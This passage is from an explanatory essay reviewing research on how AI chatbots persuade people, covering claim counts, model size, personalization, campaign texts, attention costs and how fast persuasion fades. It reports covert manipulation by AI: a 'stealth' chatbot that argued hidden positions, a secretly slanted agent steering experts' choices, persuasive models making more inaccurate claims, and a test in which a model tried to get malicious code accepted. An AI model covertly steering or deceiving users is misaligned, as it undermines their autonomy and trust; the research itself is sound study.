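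The instruction that banned the chatbots from using facts also banned rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a ban might simply make a model worse at conversation.

Chen and colleagues also reused the facts-and-evidence instruction from the 707-issue study and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but in the second experiment it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0. They then had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Opinions moved more in conversations where the person was urged to take some action, but not in those that relied heavily on sources and numbers.

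That doesn't refute the claim-count explanation, because rating how prominent the evidence is differs from counting claims. GPT-5 may make plenty of claims without special instruction. The result about urging action is also hard to interpret, since a chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the person has already been persuaded.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) shows that an AI can persuade people a little without making claims. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to change the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or schools. In one version, it offered no arguments or information and only asked questions that drew out people's own reasons for seeing things differently. This worked about as well as arguing with them, but all the effects were small, around 2.5 to 4 points.

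Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). In the 707-issue study, a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts.

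Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims. About 81% of all claims in that study were accurate, but the share fell from 78% to 62% for the most persuasive version of GPT-4o when researchers told it to use facts and evidence. Rand suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

Dana wants an assistant to reply quickly with relevant facts, which is uncomfortable because the chatbots in these experiments did the same. They differed from hers mainly in choosing facts that favored one side. Even if all those facts were true, a chatbot could still mislead her by leaving others out.

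### Do more capable models persuade better?

Bigger models persuade somewhat better. In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power moves people about 1.6 points more. The estimate was 1.8 points when they compared only models they had given the same post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text.

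Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no clear difference to how much they moved people. GPT-4o moved people more than GPT-4.5 or Grok-3 did, though those two models are probably much larger.

Post-training mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The researchers estimate that making a leading model a hundred times larger would add only 3.2 points. They don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions, so the company may have made its model more persuasive without trying to.

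The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had almost no effect on its persuasiveness. The other method used a second model, trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 for freely available models, but only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

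With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need a leading company's cooperation, and that company's safeguards won't stop them.

To estimate how persuasive these systems could be, the researchers picked the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction, training and personal information, and tested them on participants whose data they had not used in the selection. These combinations moved people 15.9 points on average, and moved those who had disagreed 26.1 points. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of which were inaccurate.

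Newer models differ in how well they persuade. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to the other side on average, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. These figures are net of changes in the control group. The side a model argued for mattered more than which model it was. Claude moved 26.2% when it argued for the more liberal policy and 11.8% when it argued against it. But each chatbot argued against what the person already thought, so the two figures come from different people, and those who held the conservative position on these issues may have been easier to move.

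So AI systems don't become steadily more persuasive as they become more capable. A model can get better at mathematics without getting better at changing minds, and a change in how a company trains it can make it more persuasive than a large increase in size would. Skeptics therefore can't assume that AI will stay only as persuasive as it is now, though model size alone doesn't predict how persuasive it will become.

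### Does it help to know the person?

Many people worry that AI will use information about them to influence them. Experiments on this have had conflicting results, partly because "personalized" has meant different things in different experiments.

In the 707-issue study, some models received the person's initial rating and written reasons for it. Others were also trained using nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 write messages tailored to people's answers from the start of the survey, and compared them with generic messages.

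Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

| Study | What the AI knew | Gain from knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (707 issues) | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes nine further facts | 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6) |
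| Argyle and colleagues | Answers from the start of the survey | No clear gain |
| Lin and colleagues (Poland) | Candidate preference, likelihood of voting, most important issue and reasons | 1.6 points (−2.9 to 6.0) |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Odds of agreeing with the AI 81% above those with a human opponent, instead of 22% |

The odds in the last row can be read as a comparison of debates against GPT-4 with debates between two people, ignoring ties. GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64% of these comparisons when it had the six facts. Without them, it had no clear advantage over a human. Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

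This gain looks much larger than those in the other studies, but it is much less certain. Each combination of opponent and information had only about 150 debates, and the 81% could be anything from 26% to 161%. On topics where people held strong opinions, the effect was not distinguishable from chance. The 707-issue study is far larger, and its estimate is small and precise.

The format may explain some of the difference too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Personal information may help most when the AI has to be brief, because a debater who can make only one argument gains a lot by picking the right one, while a chatbot that makes 25 claims will probably include it anyway. This is a guess that no experiment here tested directly.

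In the 707-issue study, the chatbots without personal information could still read and respond to everything people typed. The 0.4-point gain therefore measures only what having a profile in advance adds to what a chatbot learns during the conversation. Of these studies, only the Polish experiment told a chatbot to ignore the other person's concerns and reactions. The resulting drop in persuasion was too small to distinguish from zero, but the uncertainty interval is wide enough to include an effect of several points.

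In these experiments, no chatbot interacted with anyone for longer than one survey. By December, Dana's assistant may have a record of what she owes, whose opinion she trusts, and which arguments changed her mind in March. A record of what has already worked on her is a different kind of information from her age and party, and the experiments didn't test the effect of using it.

A skeptic can reply that the gains may be small partly because the same messages work on almost everyone, which would leave an AI little to exploit, however much it knows. This is a good argument about political issues, where a fact about the cost of a policy is equally relevant to every voter, but it is weaker for personal decisions. Whether Dana should buy an electric car depends heavily on whether she can charge it at home, so an assistant that knows where she parks can make a much stronger case, honest or not.

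### Is persuasion still weak if people are listening?

These results rule out the simplest version of the skeptical case, that people stick to their views whatever anyone tells them. About ten minutes of text moved people by around 10 points, and those who disagreed by more. Some participants may have changed their answers to please the researchers, but that wouldn't explain why some instructions and models worked better than others. In some studies, part of the shift was still there months later.

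But an AI can persuade better than any human and still have little effect if humans have almost none. In these experiments, AI moved people about 1.5 times as much as a video ad on immigration, 1.9 times as much as professional canvassers and 2.7 times as much as online workers. In the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman analyzed, contacting voters late in a general election shifted votes by 0.13 points. Multiplying that by 1.5 to 2.7 gives 0.2 to 0.35 points, which is still small. The average effect for ballot measures was 3.2 points, so the same calculation gives roughly 5 to 9 points, enough to decide many of them.

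These ratios may not carry over from conversations with paid participants to real campaigns. They could be too low for presidential races, because the chatbots in the American election experiment shifted voters' preferences about two months before the vote. But those voters had just spent several minutes on one subject with nobody arguing back, and they stated their preferences immediately afterwards.

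The researchers paid people to take part, and most participants could not choose the subject. In the election experiments they could name the issue or trait that mattered most to them, but the conversation was still about the two candidates. Participants who stayed for seven exchanges when two would have been enough were clearly interested, but they had already volunteered for a survey. Dana reads about electric cars without being paid, because she has to decide, so she may read more closely than a survey participant. She may also check more carefully, because she would be spending her own money, while a participant risks nothing by moving a slider from 40 to 53.

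The human persuaders were also all strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's lead may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. Dana's brother, for example, makes fewer claims per minute than a chatbot, but she has known him all her life.

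## How much does AI influence people in ordinary use?

In the experiments where chatbots changed people's minds, researchers chose the subject and paid participants to discuss it. People who use an assistant at home choose their own subjects and can stop whenever they like. Kalla's eight-week field experiment, published in November 2026, tested how much persuasion is possible under those conditions.

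### An eight-week field experiment

Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used the stealth chatbot, which argued against their view on an economic policy when the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot but finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while the stealth persuasion moved them by 0.034, less than a tenth as much. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an argument.

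If each group had about 1,050 people, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about √(1/1,050 + 1/1,050), or 0.044 standard deviations. The 95% interval for the stealth effect would then run from roughly −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's initial views would narrow the interval, and losing participants would widen it. So the stealth persuasion may have had no effect, or up to a third of the effect of the open conversation, but it was almost certainly less effective.

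The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade than arguments from the first few weeks of stealth persuasion.

A more important limit is that everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so the 0.034 is only the effect of adding hidden arguments to a chatbot. If ordinary chatbots also influence their users, that influence was present in every group, and the comparison does not measure it.

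### Rare arguments or weak ones?

An average shift of 0.034 could arise in very different ways. Suppose one participant in eleven discussed the policy with the stealth chatbot and moved by 0.36, as far as people did in the open conversation, while nobody else raised it. The average would be about 0.033. It would be almost the same, 0.036, if every participant discussed the policy and moved a tenth as far.

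The reason for a small average effect matters a great deal to an individual user, though not to a campaign that wants to move the whole electorate. If the arguments worked but the subject rarely came up, someone who raises it every week could be moved much further than the average user. If the subject came up often but the arguments were weak, even that person is unlikely to be moved much, at least on questions where they already have a view.

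The arguments were probably weaker, as well as rarer, than in an open conversation. In the 707-issue study, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the most persuasive systems made more than 20 claims per conversation. A chatbot helping with a household budget might make three claims about a tax before the user wants to get back to the budget, which at 0.3 points each would correspond to about one point.

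Comparing participants who raised the policy often with those who never did wouldn't fully settle this. People who keep bringing up a policy probably care and know more about it, which may make them harder or easier to persuade regardless of how many arguments they encountered.

### What it costs to get someone's attention

Kalla's conclusion is one case of a more general argument about attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. People must receive a message before they can accept it, but most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because the researchers ensure that participants receive the message.

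Skeptics can therefore accept all the laboratory results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that, in one contest, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But the potential donors were already in the conversation, whereas a canvasser at someone's door may have only a few seconds before it closes. Tadepalli calls such studies "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention for a long exchange full of information, and he thinks this willingness suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

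Simon points out that the bottleneck limits good uses of AI as well as bad ones. A health service whose chatbot is excellent at persuading smokers to quit would still have to get smokers to talk to it.

Chen and colleagues estimated what it costs to change people's views with a chatbot, including the cost of getting them to use it. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that remained a month later. They then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, and divided the cost of each conversation by the lasting effect.

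| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads that offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

AI looks cheaper on these figures, but the result depends heavily on the third column. The team asked experts what share of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to real YouTube ads. Twelve answered, with a median estimate of 14% and a lowest estimate of 1%. The calculation uses the 1% for ads but assumes that chatbots keep 100% of their effect, an imbalance the paper acknowledges. With the median estimate, an ad would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points, and each persuaded person would cost $0.05 ÷ 0.007, or about $7.

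The chatbots in that study were also older. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, newer models moved people about 1.5 times as much as an ad did. All else equal, that would cut the cost of AI persuasion to between $32 and $49 per person. This is less than $100 but several times more than $7, so it is not yet clear whether chatbots or ads give a campaign more for its money. A "persuaded" person here is someone who came to support a tuition policy, and it is easier to persuade people of that than to get them to vote for a different presidential candidate.

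People's limited attention also restricts how many of them AI can persuade. When 8,253 people saw the ad that offered payment, it led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would yield 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 people, or one in 2,300 of those who saw it. They expect a month of YouTube ads to reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, or one in 2,000. The two methods persuade a similar share of the people they reach because, although a conversation is assumed to have a hundred times the effect of a YouTube ad, fewer than one in a hundred people who see the offer of payment go on to have a conversation.

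### AI campaign texts in 2026

Some American campaigns tried to overcome this problem by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters even though he says he is "personally pretty against AI". These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person almost always writes the first text, and the chatbot takes over if the voter answers.

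Few voters answer when contacted. The last column of the table shows what the average shift across everyone contacted would be if each person who answered moved by 10 points, about the effect that chatbots had on policy views in the laboratory.

| Campaign or firm | Contacted | Answered | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm campaign cited by Tadepalli | Targeted voters | 1.7% | 0.17 |
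| Group supporting Chris Taylor for Wisconsin's Supreme Court | 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 (0.9%) | 0.09 |
| Vector Political, an AI texting firm | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (about 1%) | About 0.1 |

The group itself supplied the Wisconsin figures to Wisconsin Public Radio. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, gave NPR a second, much higher figure, saying that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both of his numbers could be right if the firm texts the same people several times. At a 10% response rate, the average shift would be a full point, but Santalucia sells the service and has a reason to quote the higher number.

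Even the small shifts in the table are probably too high. Someone who replies with "stop" or a single question hasn't had the kind of conversation that moves people 10 points in an experiment. In the campaign that Tadepalli cites, 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If they alone moved by 10 points, the average shift across everyone contacted would be 0.02 to 0.03 points. Changing people's minds about a famous candidate would also be harder than changing their minds about a policy. The pro-Harris chatbot in the 2024 experiment moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, which at a 1.7% response rate is an average shift of 0.07 points.

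The low response rates may be partly due to texting itself. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. One voter in Cleveland said she sometimes gets five a day. So the response rates are good evidence that AI can't make an unpopular channel effective, but weaker evidence about channels that people like.

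### Did AI persuasion show up in the election results?

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages were changing many minds, we would see it in election results. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the ads had worked, he would expect a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, and Republicans lost badly.

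This is evidence against the idea that AI gives a campaign overwhelming power, but much weaker evidence against smaller effects. A polling error of four points would hide a shift of 0.17 points, or even of one point, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. Most of the money also paid for ads, which voters watch like any other ad. An AI-generated video may be cheaper to make, but the experiments that worried people were mostly about conversations.

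Election results are an even worse test of what assistants do to their users. Tadepalli looks for a late swing that polls would miss. If assistants had changed people's opinions slowly over a year, pollsters would have recorded the new opinions, and the polls and the results would agree. An assistant could also change many minds without changing the vote if it made some people more favorable to rent control and others less. And the campaign experiments showed that the choice between two parties is among the hardest preferences to shift, so Dana could change her mind about her job, her car and her city's housing policy and still vote the same way.

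Tadepalli limits his argument to direct political persuasion in campaigns and on social media, and sets aside cases such as an AI system that controls what a platform recommends.

His evidence on foreign influence operations supports his point better. In 2024, OpenAI began reporting on operations that used ChatGPT to write propaganda. None of the five in its first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Models have improved a great deal since then, but these operations failed for lack of readers, and better writing wouldn't necessarily have attracted more.

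Influencing people doesn't always require a mass audience, though. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that a model in one of the institute's own tests tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Such an attempt needs only one person's attention, so it wouldn't show up in election results or reach statistics even if it succeeded.

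### When the user starts the conversation

The attention argument applies to persuaders who have to find an audience, but an assistant already has one. The most popular chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. In their cost calculation, nearly all of the expense of AI persuasion comes from recruiting people, and computing costs only about five cents per conversation. By the same arithmetic, a company that wanted to steer people already using its assistant would spend $1 per persuaded person, assuming one conversation in 20 persuades someone.

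But that figure assumes that every conversation is about the policy in question. Kalla's stealth chatbot had its users' attention for eight weeks, yet it could discuss the policy only after they mentioned the subject. People would soon stop using an assistant that kept changing the subject to college tuition. Assistants don't share a campaign's difficulty in getting people to listen, but their influence is still limited because users mostly want to talk about something else.

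People sometimes do want to talk to chatbots about politics. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advises campaigns on how to influence what chatbots tell voters. The study recommends stating a candidate's positions on specific issues clearly online and using campaign websites to provide information as well as raise money. It also found that chatbots often cite YouTube clips of old interviews. A campaign that follows this advice can reach voters without interrupting them, because the voters ask the questions. Chen and colleagues worry about a more extreme version, in which malicious actors gain control of AI systems that people rely on for political information.

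Usually nobody has told an AI assistant to persuade. It may still lean one way, but Kalla's experiment can't show whether that influences people, because it had no comparison group without a chatbot. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) included such a group. It measured the political leanings of several models, then checked whether people moved toward a model's position after talking to it. When the model answered naturally, people's views were no different from those of people who had no conversation. The result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's views did shift when the researchers told the model to argue for a side.

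This should reassure anyone who fears that a slight political slant in an assistant will influence its users, at least after a short conversation. It also fits the finding that persuasion increases with the number of claims made for one side, since simply answering questions doesn't require making many such claims.

### One policy and many small decisions

Kalla had to choose a policy before the experiment began, but most people seldom ask a chatbot about any particular policy. They do ask about decisions they are about to make. Dana, for example, needed a car, so she had a reason to discuss electric cars without being prompted. An experiment on a policy chosen in advance therefore measures influence on a subject that many participants may hardly discuss. If an assistant has any influence, it should be greatest on the subjects people raise themselves.

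Suppose an assistant helps Dana with 200 small choices in a year, such as which hotel to book or how to answer a difficult colleague, and each time it makes one option 5 percentage points more likely. On average, 10 of her choices (200 × 0.05) will come out differently. Her view of an economic policy will not change, so a study that measured only that view would find no influence.

A skeptic can reply that ten different choices don't amount to much. If the assistant favored the seaside hotel in March and the mountain one in June, Dana would have had a slightly different year but wanted the same things at the end of it. The changes matter more if they point the same way, for example toward spending more or toward avoiding conflict. They can also add up across many people, even if they matter little to each one. If a million people ask which phone to buy and the assistant makes one brand 5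 percentage points more likely, 50,000 of them will buy a different phone.

Some evidence suggests that people go along with an assistant on this kind of decision. The specialists in causal analysis who worked with a secretly slanted AI agent chose the option it was slanted toward 86% of the time. Both options were defensible, so many of the specialists may have had no preference for the agent to change, which limits what we can learn from the experiment about people's wants. But many everyday choices are like these, in that a person has no firm view and accepts a reasonable suggestion.

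Even on the economic policy, Kalla's result is about attitudes, and attitudes predicted action poorly in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Longer studies of chatbot use have their own problems. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults talked to one of four AI models once a week for four weeks and reported after each session how much their opinions had changed. The researchers assigned each person one subject, either climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation, and used hidden instructions to tell the model never to let the user change the subject. Every participant talked to an AI model, so there is no comparison with people who didn't. Of 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested. The data can show how people's reactions develop over repeated conversations,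 but participants weren't free to change the subject, a freedom that may have protected Kalla's participants.

To find out how a year with an assistant affects someone like Dana, researchers would have to let her bring her own questions, randomly vary which reasonable option the assistant favors, and record what she chooses. They could flip a coin for each question, for example, as in the experiment with the specialists. But they would need her consent, and once she knew the assistant might be steering her, she might check its advice more carefully.

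## How fast does persuasion fade, and can constant contact keep it in place?

If Dana's assistant makes office work sound dull to her in March, the effect on her career depends partly on whether she still feels that way in April. Skeptics such as Tesler and Zaller argue that most persuasion fades quickly. If they are right, even a chatbot that out-argues champion debaters may change little in the long run. But Dana will probably use the assistant again before the effect of their last conversation has faded completely, and further persuasion could restore or strengthen that effect.

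### Ads that wore off within days

The best-known evidence of fast decay comes from Texas Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign, which let researchers choose at random when his TV ads would start in 18 media markets and how heavily they would run. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports that a tracking poll interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in the weeks when the ads aired, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research center J-PAL. A week later, the effect of those ads was practically zero (−0.17 points). At the heaviest volume, the ads cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter gained, but the campaign would have had to keep paying to keep those voters.

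Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated the speed of decay more exactly. They matched about 12,000 interviews from the last two months of the 2000 presidential campaign with the TV ads aired where each person lived. The effect of an ad on people's choice between Bush and Gore fell by half in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, ads had a larger effect at first, but it fell by half in one to two days, and the researchers found no sign that any of it lasted. The ads were not assigned at random, so the estimates depend on statistical controls. The presidential ads seemed to affect only people who watched TV news, which supports the estimates.

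A single half-life is a simplification. For the same presidential data, one type of curve gave a half-life of 2 days and another gave 11 days. The curves that fit best fell steeply for a few days and then flattened. Depending on the curve, 5% to 10% of an ad's effect remained after six weeks.

Ads about issues did no better than ads about candidates. In *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021), Kalla and Broockman randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of TV ads by interest groups, either about immigration or about discrimination against transgender people. They surveyed some voters while the ads ran, some a day after the ads stopped and some three days after. Three of the four ads barely changed opinions, and the effect of the fourth was gone within a day. Voters remembered the ads and a fact from one of them, so they hadn't simply forgotten what they saw.

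### Why some opinions last longer

Survey experiments find much slower fading. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) analyzed 18 experiments that asked people the same questions again about ten days later. On average, about half of the initial effect remained. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), people read one of five real opinion pieces. The articles moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month.

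The difference may come from how people form opinions. Someone with no reason to judge a subject may form an opinion only when a pollster asks, using whatever comes to mind. An ad from last night comes to mind easily, but one from two weeks ago doesn't, so its effect disappears. Psychologists call this memory-based processing. In online processing (unrelated to the internet), a person judges each piece of information as it arrives and stores only the updated verdict, which can last long after the reasons for it are forgotten. Hill and colleagues think that most voters process ads in the memory-based way and a few in the online way, which would make the ads' effect drop steeply at first and leave a small remainder that fades slowly. Gerber and colleagues also concluded that the Texas ads had briefly brought certain thoughts to mind without changing any stored verdict.

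Research reviewed by Hill and colleagues suggests that people are more likely to store a judgment if they expect to need one. This is a reason to expect persuasion to last longer for Dana when she is choosing a car than for someone who sees a political ad at halftime of a football game. A passing remark the assistant makes about a tax while helping with her budget is more like the ad.

But contact spread over time may work differently from a single long read. In laboratory studies by Milton Lodge and colleagues, people read a list of a fictitious candidate's positions and later judged the candidate by the whole list, including positions they had forgotten. When Mitchell instead gave people one position a week, the latest one dominated their judgments. Dana's conversations also come one at a time, so the most recent may count for more than all the others.

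In Coppock's explanation, how fast persuasion fades depends on what the message contains. Using the same weighted-sum model as Druckman, he separates messages that raise the weight of an existing consideration (framing) from messages that add a new one (information). In his example, which uses invented numbers, framing raises a weight from 0.5 to 0.8, and ten days later it has fallen to 0.6, so a third of the effect is left. Information adds a new consideration with a weight of 0.3, which falls to 0.2, so two thirds of the effect is left. The experiments supported the general idea, since the effects of information lasted longer than those of framing.

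If Coppock is right, an assistant that reminds Dana of electric cars' running costs without telling her anything new would have to keep reminding her to maintain its effect on her opinion. Telling her a new fact, such as that she could charge the car cheaply overnight, would have a more lasting effect. The persuasive chatbots in the experiments relied heavily on factual claims, so their effects should fade more slowly than those of a typical campaign ad.

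### What is left of an AI conversation

Several teams went back to people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot and asked for their opinions again.

| What people talked about | Time until follow-up | Share of the initial effect left |
|---|---|---|
| UK policy issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | One month | 36% to 42% |
| College tuition for illegal immigrants (Chen and colleagues, 2025) | About a month | About 38% |
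| Harris or Trump (Lin and colleagues) | More than a month | 25% to 34% |
| UK policy issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

These effects lasted far longer than those of the Texas ads. The American election result is the least secure. Lin and colleagues obtained the 34% by comparing each person's change right after the conversation with their change by the follow-up. To get 25%, they assumed that the 16% of participants who didn't come back had fully returned to their old views. Both figures depend on a correlation between two changes in the same person. A direct comparison of the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups gave a similar share, 26%, but it was not distinguishable from zero. A quarter of the original 2.9-point gap is only about 0.75 points, which would take a very large sample to detect.

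The longest follow-up took place in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to an AI or a human persuader about UK policies. Of these, 2,782 rated the policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among those who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders, who included the elite debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The researchers had not originally planned the follow-up, but people in the AI and human groups returned at similar rates.

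Skeptics can point out that a person who had one conversation with a highly persuasive AI was, ten months later, less than 2 points from where they would otherwise have been. Worriers can reply that the conversation lasted only about 14 minutes, and that these people had spent most of a year hearing about politics from everyone else. The researchers also point out that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling the experimenters what they wanted to hear.

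The AI results also seem to follow a curve that drops fast and then flattens. If 39% of an effect is left after 30 days, its half-life is about 22 days. If that half-life stayed constant, a 12.9-point effect would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months, but 1.9 points remained. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies with different AI models, so the comparison is rough, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

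Results vary in other follow-up studies. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people had conversations with GPT-4 that were meant to make them more sure of their political views, meant to make them less sure, or about something else. The conversations meant to lower confidence did so, and the effect persisted for up to 21 days, but those meant to raise it failed. If that holds generally, lasting AI influence may be more likely to weaken people's confidence in their opinions than to strengthen it. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor corrected false beliefs better than a textbook did. Two months later its lead had shrunk, but both groups were still more accurate than a control group.

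A few studies found no fading. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people rate themselves as more open to being wrong, and the effect was the same size 14 days later. With 400 participants, though, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that up to half of the effect had faded. A small experiment on moral judgments, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found a larger shift after two weeks than on the day of the conversation.

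### How constant contact could hold an effect in place

All of these studies measure what is left after the persuader has stopped, but an assistant doesn't stop. Hill and colleagues argue that short-lived effects become long-lived if the communication causing them is constant, and give wartime propaganda and the ongoing quarrel between political parties as examples.

A simple formula shows how much difference this could make. Suppose each conversation moves Dana by *e* points in the same direction, a conversation comes every *D* days, and whatever shift she has halves every *h* days. Between one conversation and the next, her shift shrinks to a fraction 2^(−D/h) of what it was, and then the new conversation adds *e*. The shift grows until the amount lost between conversations equals the amount each one adds. If *L* is the level just after a conversation, then at that point

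L = L × 2^(−D/h) + e, which gives L = e / (1 − 2^(−D/h))

Suppose each conversation moves her by 1 point and the effect fades with Hill and colleagues' half-life of 4 days. With daily contact, a fraction of 2^(−1/4), or 0.84, survives until the next conversation, so the level settles at 1 / (1 − 0.84), or about 6.3 points. With weekly contact, only 0.30 survives and the level settles at about 1.4 points. The table gives the results for other half-lives, including the 22 days that the AI studies imply for the first month.

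| Half-life | Daily contact | Weekly contact | Monthly contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 days | 6.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 11 days | 16.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 22 days | 32.2 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

On these assumptions, repeated weak persuasion has more effect over time than a single strong attempt. With a half-life of 22 days, a conversation that moved Dana by 10 points would leave a shift of 1.1 points after ten weeks. Weekly conversations that each moved her by 1 point would add up to a shift of about 4.5 points by then, and she would stay there for as long as they continued.

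The formula can also lower an estimate. In the opening example, Dana had 40 conversations a year, or about one every nine days, and each moved her a quarter of a point. If half of every shift lasted, they left her 5 points from where she began. With a half-life of 22 days, her shift would settle at only 1.0 point, and with a half-life of 4 days, at 0.3. It would come close to 5 points only if the half-life were several months. A fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months implies a half-life of 109 days, which would give Dana a shift of 4.0 points by the end of the year.

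The long run is harder to predict when decay slows over time. Under one of the curves that best fit the presidential ads, about (1 + *t*)^(−0.62) of the initial effect remains after *t* days. The half-life is only 2 days, but the tail is so long that the total effect of daily contact never levels off. If each contact added 1 point, the total would reach 7.6 points after a month and 22.7 after a year. Hill and colleagues had only six weeks of data, so the one-year figure is too speculative to take literally. Still, a short half-life alone is not enough to show that steady contact is harmless.

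The larger numbers in the table are also suspect. A nudge of 1 point a day can hardly hold someone 32 points from where she started on a 100-point scale. If it could, every advertiser with a daily slot would have enormous influence over the public. The formula assumes that a new nudge has its full effect on someone who has already had thirty of them.

### Do repeated messages add up?

Hill and colleagues can't settle this, because their model also adds up the remaining effects of each day's ads. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* tested it more directly in an experiment on climate change. The researchers gave 2,588 people either one persuasive message or three, spaced two days or a week apart, and followed them for up to ten weeks.

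A week after treatment, 32% of the effect was left in people who had received one message. That implies a half-life of 4.3 days, very close to the estimate for presidential ads. Three messages persuaded people no more than one did, although with this half-life the formula predicts that, right after the last message, three weekly messages should have 1.4 times the effect of one, and three messages two days apart should have 2.2 times the effect. A week after three messages, 83% of the effect was left, whereas the formula predicts that the effect fades at the same rate however many messages people received.

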